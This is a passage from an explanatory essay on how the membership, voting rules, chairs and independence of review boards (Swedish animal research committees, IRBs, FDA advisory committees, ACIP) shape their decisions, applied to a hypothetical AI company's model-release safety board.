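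If the outsiders vote as a bloc, the majority matters much more. The fourth outsider adds about 25 points, because the outsiders can then block a release without any insider's vote, and a fifth adds nothing. Real outsiders would probably be somewhere in between. Four people from one campaign group would vote more like a bloc than a lawyer, a nurse, a security researcher and a retired teacher would. So a company that guarantees outsiders a majority may give them much more or much less control than it intends, depending on whom it picks.

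The other part of the argument is that a second outsider can give the first one courage. Tjärnström, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees*, cite earlier research showing that people find it easier to stick to an opinion when they feel less alone in it. Suppose a lone outsider on the example board is so uncomfortable that her chance of voting to block falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but recovers when a second outsider joins. The board then blocks the release 4.2 percent of the time with one outsider and 12.3 percent with two, so the second outsider adds eight percentage points instead of six. A researcher who had only a real board's decisions would struggle to tell this effect from the effect of the second outsider's own vote.

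The court studies suggest that one person can be enough to change decisions. But the appeals panels had only three judges and the Gothenburg court four, so one person was a third or a quarter of the group. A quarter of the seats on a Swedish animal research committee would be three or four people. The court studies can't show whether influence depends on the number of such members or on their share of the seats.

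The Swedish committees have many lay seats, but this does not seem to have given all their lay members confidence. Tjärnström and colleagues asked committee members in a 2013 survey whether the climate for discussion was good, whether others listened to them and took them seriously, and whether they could influence the outcome. On a combined scale from 4 to 20, the median researcher scored 19 and the median lay member from an animal welfare organization scored 11. Eighty-two percent of the researchers thought the committee considered all the relevant ethical aspects, compared with 25 percent of the animal welfare members. Fewer than half of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and discontented members may have been more likely to reply, but the gap is very wide.

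This counts against the idea that a large lay share is enough, but not against critical mass itself, because lay members are not all allies. Only two of a committee's 14 members come from animal welfare organizations. In the survey, the animal welfare members scored highest on sympathy for the animals, while the lay members from political parties scored highest on sympathy for the patients who might benefit. So most of the lay seats went to people with a strong sympathy for the purpose of the research. If new lay members shared that sympathy, raising the lay share from a third to half would probably not produce many refusals.

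### Why reserved seats sometimes change little, or backfire

Political parties also supplied the lay members of Gothenburg's court, but there a single lay member could change a verdict. The members who changed verdicts seemed to care about something specific to the case, and each had one vote in four. A politician on an animal research committee has one vote in 14 and may have no particular view about animal research.

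A later government inquiry, *Etisk prövning av djurförsök* (Emmervall, 2002), found that some lay members were retired researchers. Emmervall wanted to keep the even split, because scientists are no better than anyone else at weighing an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment. But she recommended that nobody with clear ties to animal research, past or present, should have a lay seat. Without such a rule, a committee can meet its quota with people who differ little from the members they replace.

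Lay members also need to understand what they are voting on. In nearly a third of the applications that Jörgensen and colleagues examined, the main technical part didn't mention harm to the animals. One plain-language summary said the animals would suffer no negative effects, although the committee had classed the project as severe, so a lay member who relied on the summary would have seen nothing to object to. Djurskyddet Sverige's *Problem med den djurförsöksetiska prövningen drabbar försöksdjuren* (2026) reports that members nominated by animal welfare groups describe their workload as unreasonable and the applications as too long and complex for anyone to judge the suffering or the benefit. Djurskyddet Sverige is itself an animal welfare group, but its complaint fits what Jörgensen and colleagues found.

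Reserving seats for critics can also make other members more defensive. *Bringing in the controversy* draws on interviews with 20 Swedish committee members in 2006 and 2007. Some basic researchers among them saw their task as defending science against activists who wanted to block it. "We have to be there to make it easier for science," one said. If such members attend meetings to cancel out the critics' votes, adding critics may produce more dissents but not more refusals.

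Sitting on the committees may have changed the animal welfare representatives more than it changed the committees' decisions. Forsman found that the representatives had grown used to animal experiments and worked on improving them piece by piece, while fundamental criticism had become much rarer. Regeringen summarizes similar findings from interviews in 1992. The representatives wanted far fewer experiments but seldom voted against one, and the interviewers suspected that the representatives had to adapt to have any influence at all. The interviewers also thought that researchers gained the most from the committees, which hardly hindered their work and let them feel that society, including the animal welfare movement, had approved it.

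The movement had feared roughly this in the 1970s, when it declined to support creating the committees because they might legitimize the experiments it wanted to abolish. In 1990 the committees' approval also gained legal weight. Local health boards had banned a few experiments that the committees had approved, so parliament changed the law: an animal in an approved experiment no longer counted as suffering unnecessarily. The government argued that the committees had already examined the experiment thoroughly and from all sides. The lay seats were supposed to help ensure that kind of examination, so they may have helped some experiments go ahead that a local board would otherwise have stopped.

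## Voting rules, chairs and assigned reviewers

In the mid-1990s, at least one member dissented from about a fifth of the approvals that Swedish animal research committees gave. The experiments went ahead because approval required only a majority. If a single objection could have stopped an experiment, and the same members had cast the same votes, the committees would have refused about 21 percent of applications instead of 1 percent.

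### Six ways to reach a verdict

Suppose a company can't release a model until a seven-member board approves it. The table shows what approval requires under six common rules if every member attends and votes.

| Rule | What approval takes | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Four yes votes | Any four members |
| Supermajority (here two-thirds) | Five yes votes | Any three members |
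| Unanimity | Seven yes votes | Any one member |
| Single-member veto | Usually a majority, and no veto | Any member who holds a veto |
| Consensus | Discussion until nobody still objects | Anyone willing to keep objecting |
| Decision after advice | A yes from the chair or an executive, who hears the board first | The chair or executive |

A unanimity rule gives every member a veto. A company could also give a veto to one person, such as the only outsider, and let the rest decide by majority. Consensus resembles unanimity, but a member with doubts can let a decision pass without voting for it, and someone, usually the chair, has to judge when objections have ended. If an executive makes the final decision after hearing the board, the board's votes are advisory, and a new member can change the outcome only by influencing the executive, directly or through colleagues.

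Each rule also needs a default, meaning what happens if the board doesn't reach the required number of votes. The default can reverse the effect of requiring unanimity. One member can stop a release if it needs everyone's approval, or let it through if blocking it needs everyone's vote. In either case, a company could truthfully say that its board decides unanimously. On the example board, each of the seven insiders votes to block a dangerous release with probability 0.2. The board would block 79 percent of dangerous releases under the first rule and about one in 78,000 under the second.

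The default outcome matters under majority rule too, because an absence can produce a tie. Six insiders would block a dangerous release 9.9 percent of the time if a three-three tie stopped the release, but 1.7 percent of the time if a tie let it through. When an IRB's vote is tied, the study is not approved.

### The example board under a veto

If any one member of the example board can block a release, a dangerous release gets through only if all seven members miss the danger. Seven insiders therefore block it with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79.0 percent. An outsider votes to block with probability 0.6, so replacing one insider with an outsider raises that probability to 1 − 0.8⁶ × 0.4, or 89.5 percent.

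A board that can easily block dangerous releases can also easily block safe ones. Suppose an insider votes to block a safe release with probability 0.02 and an outsider with probability 0.10. If any member can veto a release, a board of seven insiders wrongly blocks 13.2 percent of safe releases, and a board of six insiders and one outsider blocks 20.3 percent. The next table gives the rates of both errors for different voting thresholds, again assuming that members vote independently.

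| Votes needed to block | Dangerous releases blocked: seven insiders | Dangerous releases blocked: six insiders, one outsider | Safe releases blocked: seven insiders | Safe releases blocked: six insiders, one outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 89.5% | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 58.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 24.6% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

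The outsider adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of blocking a dangerous release if every member has a veto, but only three under majority rule. She adds the most, almost 16 points, when blocking takes two votes, because the six insiders are more likely to cast exactly one vote to block than none.

Changing the voting rule can affect a board's decisions more than changing its members. In an example with invented numbers, seven insiders who can each veto a release block more dangerous releases than seven outsiders voting by majority, who block 71 percent. The veto makes up for the insiders being worse at spotting danger, but it also leads them to block 13.2 percent of safe releases, compared with 0.3 percent for the outsiders.

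The value of a veto depends on how common dangerous releases are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, and the board has one outsider. If every member has a veto, the board stops about 45 of the dangerous releases and 193 of the safe ones. If blocking takes two votes, it stops 29 dangerous releases and 16 safe ones. The veto stops 16 more dangerous releases but also stops 177 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous release is at least 11 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is less likely for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

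Requiring two votes to block a release works badly as a compromise if the insiders all think alike. In the earlier example of correlated votes, the insiders all miss the danger in four out of five dangerous releases. An outsider who spots it in those cases has no second vote, so a two-vote rule blocks only 20 percent of dangerous releases, the same as a majority rule. Giving the outsider a veto raises this to 68 percent, so a lone outsider needs a veto most when the insiders share the same blind spots.

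### When members vote strategically

These calculations assume that members vote the same way whatever the rule. But a member who knows that her vote alone will stop a release may hesitate to cast it, and economists have shown that this hesitation may be reasonable.

The usual mathematical case for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that each member independently has the same chance, better than half, of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the board grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority on a seven-member board is right 71 percent of the time.

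If each member is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. Three insiders voting by majority would block 10.4 percent of dangerous releases, and seven would block only 3.3 percent.

The theorem also assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered jurors who vote strategically instead. When a conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have presumably seen signs of guilt, so a juror who leans toward innocence has reason to distrust her own reading and convict. But if all 12 jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict no longer means that each of them found the evidence convincing.

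The same thing can happen on a review board. Suppose a release is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and approving a dangerous release is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Each of seven members reads the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time, they can't talk to each other, and approval takes all seven votes. If the others vote according to their own readings, a worried member's vote matters only when all six of them found the evidence reassuring. Six reassuring readings and one worrying one make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the release is safe, so she should vote to approve it.

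If every worried member always voted to approve, the votes would carry no information. The members therefore settle into an equilibrium, where no member would do better by voting differently. Here a worried member votes to approve about 68 percent of the time.

| Rule and behavior | Dangerous releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest voting | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Unanimity to approve, honest voting | 0.001% | 79.0% |
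| Unanimity to approve, strategic voting | 12.5% | 37.2% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity produces more of both kinds of error than majority rule does. Under unanimity, a larger board can also be more likely to approve a dangerous release, since three strategic voters would approve only 7.9 percent of them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

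Real jurors and board members can talk, and a split jury can end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication and mistrials to the model separately. With either one, under fairly general conditions, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

A deferral is a review board's closest equivalent to a mistrial. A worried member who can ask for another month of tests doesn't have to choose between approving the release and ending it, so she has less reason to talk herself out of her worry.

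It is also unclear whether a stricter rule makes members talk more. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that keeps collecting information until enough members vote for one option. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule makes it easier for impatient members to end the process too soon. But Feddersen said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen, *Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002). Both could be right, because a rule can keep a meeting going without giving anyone a reason to admit their doubts.

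### Discussion in the laboratory

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested three voting rules on groups of volunteers: simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Members had the same interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. When members could not talk before voting, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the direction the theory predicted. When they could talk, the differences shrank considerably, and groups made more efficient decisions under every rule.

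This is good evidence against relying on the strategic-voting figures above, which assume that members don't talk to each other. It also suggests that a company might gain more from getting every board member to say what they know than from switching from majority rule to unanimity. But unlike the groups in these experiments, a board may have to get through 15 protocols in an afternoon, and its members may have to disagree with a senior colleague they will see again the next day. If only a few members talk, the voting rule could matter more than it did in the experiments.

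### Voting in turn at the FDA

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) examines whether members of FDA advisory committees copied the votes they had just heard. It quotes an exchange from a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, where the chair asked members to vote aloud, one after another. The first member called on admitted hoping that somebody else would have to start on such a hard question.

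Since August 1, 2007, members of FDA's advisory committees have voted at the same time, normally by pressing a button, and have announced and explained their votes only after the count. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reported that the aim was to stop members from influencing one another's votes. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) adds that a comment made during a vote could change how later voters understood the question. The agency decided against secret ballots because it wants to know what each expert thinks. Members therefore can't see how others are voting before they vote, but they still have to dissent in public.

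Unanimous votes became much less common. Newham and Midjord counted 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when they voted in turn and 29 percent when they voted simultaneously. Members may agree because they copy earlier votes or because the evidence is clear. To separate these explanations, Newham and Midjord built a model in which some members rely only on their own judgment and others also consider earlier votes. They estimated the size of each group from the exact order of the votes, and used the simultaneous votes to learn how members behave when they have nobody to copy.

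About half of the members took earlier votes into account, but this usually didn't change how they voted. Only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which would have gone the other way if the member had ignored the earlier votes. That is about one vote per question on a committee of 12. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 percent compared with 38 percent), much as less experienced lay judges were more easily swayed in Gothenburg. A company that invites a different outsider to each review may therefore get votes that are less independent than if it kept the same outsider for years.

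Newham and Midjord found that consumer representatives were about 13 percentage points less likely to vote yes than comparable members when everyone voted at the same time, but only about one point less likely when members voted in turn. Zuckerman's finding that consumer representatives voted just like doctors came from 1998 to 2005, when members normally voted in turn, so the procedure may have hidden a real difference of opinion. The FDA may also have chosen different kinds of consumer representatives in later years, and in the model they weren't especially easy to sway. Still, researchers who compare lay members with experts should check whether members voted simultaneously or in turn before concluding that the two groups think alike.

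*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* explains the fall in unanimity differently. In the 563 meetings it covers, from 1999 to 2016, unanimous votes fell from 45 to 26 percent, or from 45 to 32 percent after adjusting for changes in the committees, the products and the questions. In its explanation, a member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons can stay quiet during the discussion, while one who has to vote at the same time as everyone else needs to ask questions first.

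The transcripts fit this explanation. After 2007, members discussed a wider range of subjects, as measured by how widely the meanings of their words varied. They directed more of their questions to one another, and the quieter members did more of the talking. The broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall could have been due to chance, though herding could also have contributed.

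Under either procedure, committees with a wider range of professions had broader discussions. A larger share of consumer representatives seemed to have the same effect, but the evidence was weak. Discussions were also broader when members had often met before, perhaps because people find it easier to raise an odd point among colleagues they know.

The recommendations may have improved as well. Before the change, committees recommended 70 drugs that the FDA then approved, and companies later withdrew or discontinued 6 of them over safety or effectiveness. After the change, the figure was 5 of 145. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 from before the change later needed one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. The committees recommended 67 percent of drugs before the change and 72 percent after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

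The voting procedure probably doesn't explain all of this. Every committee switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on financial conflicts during these years. Problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. A statistical model that adjusted for this still showed fewer new boxed warnings, but the difference in withdrawals could have been due to chance. The estimated drop in the rate of new warnings was 94 percent, which seems far too large to come from the order of votes alone.

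Simultaneous voting doesn't stop early speakers from influencing the other members. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members seated where they spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This was true both when the panel voted in turn and when it voted simultaneously, so hearing earlier votes can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the first speakers set the terms of the discussion, and most members settled on a view before the later speakers spoke. On the FDA's committees, the chair and the committee's executive secretary decided where members sat.

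An FDA committee only gives advice, but a split vote may still affect the agency's decision. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority ones. Part of that gap must come from unanimous cases being easier.

### Who gets to speak

In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied IRB meetings at eight leading US medical centers and found that the chair and the primary reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion of a protocol, while other members contributed little. In an early report from the same project, Lidz and colleagues wrote that the other members joined in only under unusual circumstances.

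In some surveys, the average IRB has 15 or more members, though US law requires only five. Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do the same work just as well. If they are right, about ten people on a typical board make little difference to its decisions, whatever their backgrounds.

A count of who speaks isn't enough to support that conclusion. Quiet members still vote, and on the FDA's device panels some of those who spoke least were the most likely to vote no. The unusual cases when other members speak up may also be the disputed ones, where one person is most likely to change the verdict. Cutting the board to five might therefore leave the decisions on nearly all studies unchanged but alter the occasional disputed one.

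UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* explains that US law lets a board vote without its chair but not without its non-scientist. Chairs do much of the talking, and in practice the university's chair or an alternate chair comes to every meeting. The law requires the non-scientist to attend but doesn't assign that person a task at the meeting.

Assigned reviewers have influence partly because, on some boards, only they receive the full file. At Mid Michigan College, the chair chooses at least two reviewers for each new protocol. *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards* describes four boards in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, three of which have two reviewers check each application and also recommend whether to approve it. A member who disagrees then has to argue against two colleagues who know the study better.

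English committees work in a similar way, though they rely on discussion more than votes. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, observed eight meetings at which committees reviewed 17 applications. Two members who had read the application closely opened the discussion, and the chair collected questions for the researcher, who then came in to answer them. Afterwards the members kept talking until they reached an opinion.

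Sidaway, Collett and Kolstoe asked 151 members of English research ethics committees how they reached their opinions (*Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, 2023). Discussion was by far the most common theme in the answers. Members said that they usually reached a consensus and occasionally voted. They described the chair as quite influential, and according to one group's notes, different chairs used different methods, including "ask" and "tell". The members were generally pleased with how their committees worked, but they were speaking at events run by the authority that oversees the committees, and that authority's staff took most of the notes.

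On the English committees, a form with ten headings, such as risks and consent, used to go only to the lead reviewers. The committees have since put it online, where every member can read it and add comments before the meeting. This could help the other members, because a lay member can now record a concern before the lead reviewer frames the discussion. Not everyone uses the form, and the chair or lead reviewer usually still takes the committee through it.

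Chairs can also influence what a board votes on. FDA guidance lets an advisory committee's chair propose a question the agency didn't ask, after checking with its officials. It also lets the chair reword a question after a vote and hold another vote. Before a vote, the chair or the responsible official is supposed to ask all members for their views, including those who can't vote. A similar instruction could help IRBs. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* reports that a few people often dominate IRB discussions through authority, expertise or personality. It recommends that boards check minutes or recordings for voices that are regularly missing, or survey members on whether colleagues listen to their views.

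On the example board, the chair's choice of reviewers could matter more than the company's choice of members. Suppose the board decides by majority, and its one outsider persuades her colleagues, as in the earlier example, but only when she is one of the two assigned reviewers. If the chair picks reviewers at random, she is picked two times in seven, and the board blocks 9.9 percent of dangerous releases. It would block 18.2 percent if the chair always picked her and 6.6 percent if the chair never did. Putting her on the board raised the figure only from 3.3 to 6.6 percent.

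## Independence and the power to appoint

A chair can choose which members review a proposal, but someone else usually appoints the members, pays them and decides how long they stay. A company that wanted easy approvals could use those powers to get them without changing the board's voting rule.

### Outsiders who aren't independent

A board member is independent of an organization if neither she nor anyone close to her stands to gain by pleasing it or lose by displeasing it. An outsider is someone who doesn't work there. Suppose an AI company pays a professor $100,000 a year to sit on its safety review board, and the chief executive decides each January whether to renew her contract. She is an outsider but hardly independent. An engineer on the same board is an insider, but if the company can't dismiss, demote or replace him for five years, he may find it easier than the professor does to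 refuse a release.

| Tie | Why it might sway a vote |
|---|---|
| Pay | The member could lose a salary, fees or consulting work |
| Equity | Approval could raise the value of shares the member owns |
| Career | A boss or possible future employer may remember the vote |
| Friendship | A refusal would hurt someone the member likes |
| Reappointment | Whoever fills the seat could give it to somebody more agreeable |

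The US rule on unaffiliated members doesn't stop an institution from choosing those members, paying them for their time or replacing them. Kanter and Mankowitz found that many of the FDA's patient and consumer representatives were active in groups funded by drug companies, but they note that the agency's efforts to curb conflicts of interest have focused on its scientific members.

On the example board, replacing an insider with an outsider raises the chance of blocking a dangerous release from 3.3 to 6.6 percent. If fear of losing her seat halves the outsider's chance of voting to block, the board's chance rises only to 4.2 percent. If the company instead keeps all seven insiders but protects their jobs, and this raises each one's chance of voting to block from 0.2 to 0.3, the board blocks 12.6 percent of dangerous releases. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much job protection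 would change an engineer's vote. But if insiders approve releases partly out of fear, protecting their jobs could do more than adding one outsider whom the company can drop.

An independent member can still be closed-minded. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on FDA advisory committees, separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", which means being too convinced of something already. For example, a lifelong opponent of animal research may have no ties to anyone and still never vote for an animal experiment.

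### Colleagues reviewing colleagues

Some IRB members review studies in which they have a conflict of interest, despite the rule against it. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) cites a 2006 survey by Campbell and colleagues in which 36 percent of IRB members had financial relationships with industry. Among members with conflicts, 23 percent never disclosed them to the board and 19 percent always voted anyway. The paper also cites research that found a third of medical centers' boards didn't require members to disclose financial conflicts.

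Klitzman's own evidence, from his 46 interviews, is mostly about ties that a financial disclosure form would not reveal. "We are all part of the same club," one co-chair told him. When a researcher came in to explain his study, the men on her board were so chummy with him that it reminded her of a locker room. She wondered whether a regional board with no personal relationships would be stricter.

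Such ties can also make members harsher, since a member may want to delay a competitor's study. Klitzman doubts that the two effects cancel out, because a board may lean more one way than the other at any given time.

Boards often let members decide whether to withdraw from a review. One board told a resident, a doctor still in training, that he could skip reviewing his own department's studies, since his seniors might resent his criticism. He reviewed them anyway and told his seniors what he thought was wrong. He had an obvious career tie and seems to have ignored it, so a list of members' ties wouldn't have predicted his behavior.

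Excluding everyone with ties to a study can also deprive a board of useful knowledge. One board's cardiologist consulted for all the companies and so couldn't review their studies, which left nobody on the board who knew the field. Another board let a member explain his research group's plan to give healthy people a drug, a plan that had looked "a little crazy" on paper. The board was still tough on the group's studies, and the co-chair thought his presence had helped on balance.

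Institutions have conflicts of interest too. At one university, researchers wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as higher-paid staff. The president and administration blocked the study, citing the confidentiality of the records. Klitzman's interviewee suspected that they were afraid of what it would find. If that's true, a conflict of interest led to the refusal, and a high refusal rate doesn't prove independence.

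These accounts come from people on the boards, and Klitzman did not observe meetings or read the records. His interviews show that ties are common and that boards handle them informally, but not how often these ties change a board's decision.

### Money and votes at the FDA

FDA advisory committees offer better evidence on the influence of money, because their members disclose financial interests and cast recorded votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the interests and votes of 1,379 members. The data covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study. Members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. Members who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias.

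One possible reason is that an adviser with five clients depends less on each of them, and so has less to lose by annoying one, than an adviser with a single client. Some of the other clients may also sell competing drugs. If this explanation is right, a second tie partly offsets the first.

Another possibility is that the two groups contain different kinds of people. Companies compete to hire leading experts, so advisers with many clients may know more than those with only one, and be harder to impress. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, another study of FDA drug committees, gives this some support. It found a consistent but weak link between having a conflict, as the FDA narrowly defines it, and voting for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained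 votes better than conflicts did under either definition.

These ties were not assigned at random, so the bias among members tied to one sponsor could partly reflect opinions they held before the payments. An expert who already thinks highly of a company's drugs may be more willing to work for it, and would have voted for its drugs without the money.

Excluding members with conflicts would have changed few recommendations, only five in the Searle Civil Justice Institute's large sample. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports on research that reached a similar conclusion. The pivotal-member formula helps explain why. On the example board, one expert's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split three-three, which happens a quarter of the time. If a conflict raised that expert's chance of voting yes by 10 percentage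 points, the board's chance of recommending a drug would rise by only about 2.5 points.

But these recounts remove only the vote of a member with a conflict of interest, not the member's influence on the discussion. If that member persuaded two colleagues, their votes still count, so the recounts probably understate the effect of keeping such members out of the meeting. They also leave out the difficulty of finding replacements. The FDA's commissioner asked the National Academies for advice because conflicts of interest were making it harder for the agency to use its committees.

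The FDA also controls how often it asks for advice. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, note that only 21 percent of the agency's approvals of new chemical entities in 2001 followed a committee meeting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA consulted its committees less often between 2010 and 2021. When the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more likely to favor approval. The FDA may have good reasons for holding fewer meetings, but even an independent committee can't affect decisions it isn't consulted on.

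### Coast IRB

FDA advisers may have ties to a company whose drug they review, but their committee doesn't depend on that company's fees. A commercial review board may get all of its income from the companies whose studies it reviews. In 2009 it came out that one of these boards, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, had approved a dangerous study of a product that didn't exist.

*Human Subjects Research*, Kutz's (2009) testimony to Congress, describes a sting in which GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and Adhesiabloc, a product to help women heal after surgery. They based Adhesiabloc on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. Adhesiabloc matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

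The investigators sent their protocol to three independent boards, which they had picked because the initial paperwork was light. None of the boards questioned the forged documents, but two asked for additional material that the investigators could not fabricate. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and an employee there later called the protocol "junk". The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions, and a member who said he had 15 years' experience there called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

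Coast approved the study on condition that the company rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote it using medical information from the internet, and the board then voted seven to none in favor. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared it for sale, and Coast accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. Coast had asked for a more readable consent form, the kind of improvement lay members usually ask for, but the study should never have gone ahead.

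Coast had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 researchers or institutions had named it in the assurances they filed with HHS, a first step toward federal research money. At a congressional hearing, Representative Bart Stupak accused Coast of caring more about its finances than about patients' lives. According to BioWorld, Coast replied that GAO had committed fraud and that no patient in a trial Coast reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

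The FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five "serious violations". Coast agreed to stop approving new studies and to halt enrollment in existing ones, and in April 2009 it announced that it would close. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that Coast had to hand over about 300 active trials.

Fees alone can't explain the approval, because the other two boards were also independent and presumably charged for their reviews. GAO didn't compare the three boards' members, so nobody can tell whether the boards decided differently because of who sat on them, what their staff checked or how much time they had.

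The vote was unanimous, so four of the seven members would have had to vote differently to stop the study. But a single member might have stopped it by looking up the device or asking to see the animal tests. That member would have needed the habit of checking what applicants write, but not unusual values or much expertise.

But a board that depends on fees has less reason to hire such a person. A director told Klitzman that drug companies send more research to boards that work quickly. Another interviewee had heard colleagues say that private boards would accept a design that the university's board wouldn't. GAO set up a fake review board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. So if Coast had appointed stricter members, some of its clients might have gone to other boards,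 leaving the people in their trials no safer.

### Replacing a whole committee

Owners and executives can change a board gradually by choosing each new member carefully. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., changed one all at once on June 9, 2025, when he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and its advice helps determine which vaccines insurers and government health programs cover.

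Kennedy began naming replacements two days later. Before the end of the month, the new committee voted that flu vaccines should no longer contain the preservative thimerosal. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling, describes this vote and two others that changed ACIP's existing recommendations. In September the committee stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination and left the decision to patients and their doctors. In December it voted eight to three for a similar change to hepatitis B vaccination of newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change* (Lee, 2025) reports that the committee also recommended against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four.

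Nobody knows how the dismissed members would have voted, but the new committee was overturning ACIP's own earlier recommendations, and the old members seem very unlikely to have made all these changes within six months. This is the clearest case in medicine of membership changing a committee's decisions, though every member was replaced. In December, replacing two of the eight members who voted yes with opponents would still have left a vote of six to five in favor, enough to pass if only a simple majority was required.

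The loss of precedent may also help explain why the change was so fast. If Stark is right that boards judge new cases by their old ones, one newcomer among 16 experienced colleagues would probably have learned ACIP's habits from them. Kennedy replaced every voting member, so none remained to teach those habits to the new members.

But Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organizations from the working groups that study the evidence and draft the recommendations, so some of the effect may have come from changes in the evidence that reached the members rather than from the change in membership.

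The new members may also have made less difference to vaccine policy than to ACIP's advice, because the government sometimes acted without the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC's director cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. Neither consulted ACIP first. If the old members had stayed and voted no, Kennedy might have tried to make the same changes another way.

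The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that Kennedy had skipped the usual vetting to appoint people who shared his opposition to vaccines. HHS had presented the change as a way to restore public trust. In January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found it plausible that the new committee was unfairly tilted toward vaccine skeptics, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward*. In March he ruled that the groups were likely to win. By his count, only about six of the committee's 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines, as History of Vaccines' *When Judge Hits Pause* explains.

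The courts haven't settled the case, but the votes fit the plaintiffs' account. If Kennedy did choose members for their views, the votes mostly reflected his preference, though the three dissents in December suggest his control was incomplete. In that case, ACIP's advice changed because he used the power to appoint, which doesn't show what would happen if a company added a nurse or a security researcher to a board in good faith. The Gothenburg court is more useful for that question, because nobody there chose lay judges with a particular case in mind.

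Murphy's March order suspended the three votes, the January cuts and the appointments of 13 members, which left ACIP without a quorum. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer asked the appeals court to lift that suspension so that Kennedy could rebuild the committee. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some judges seemed doubtful about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

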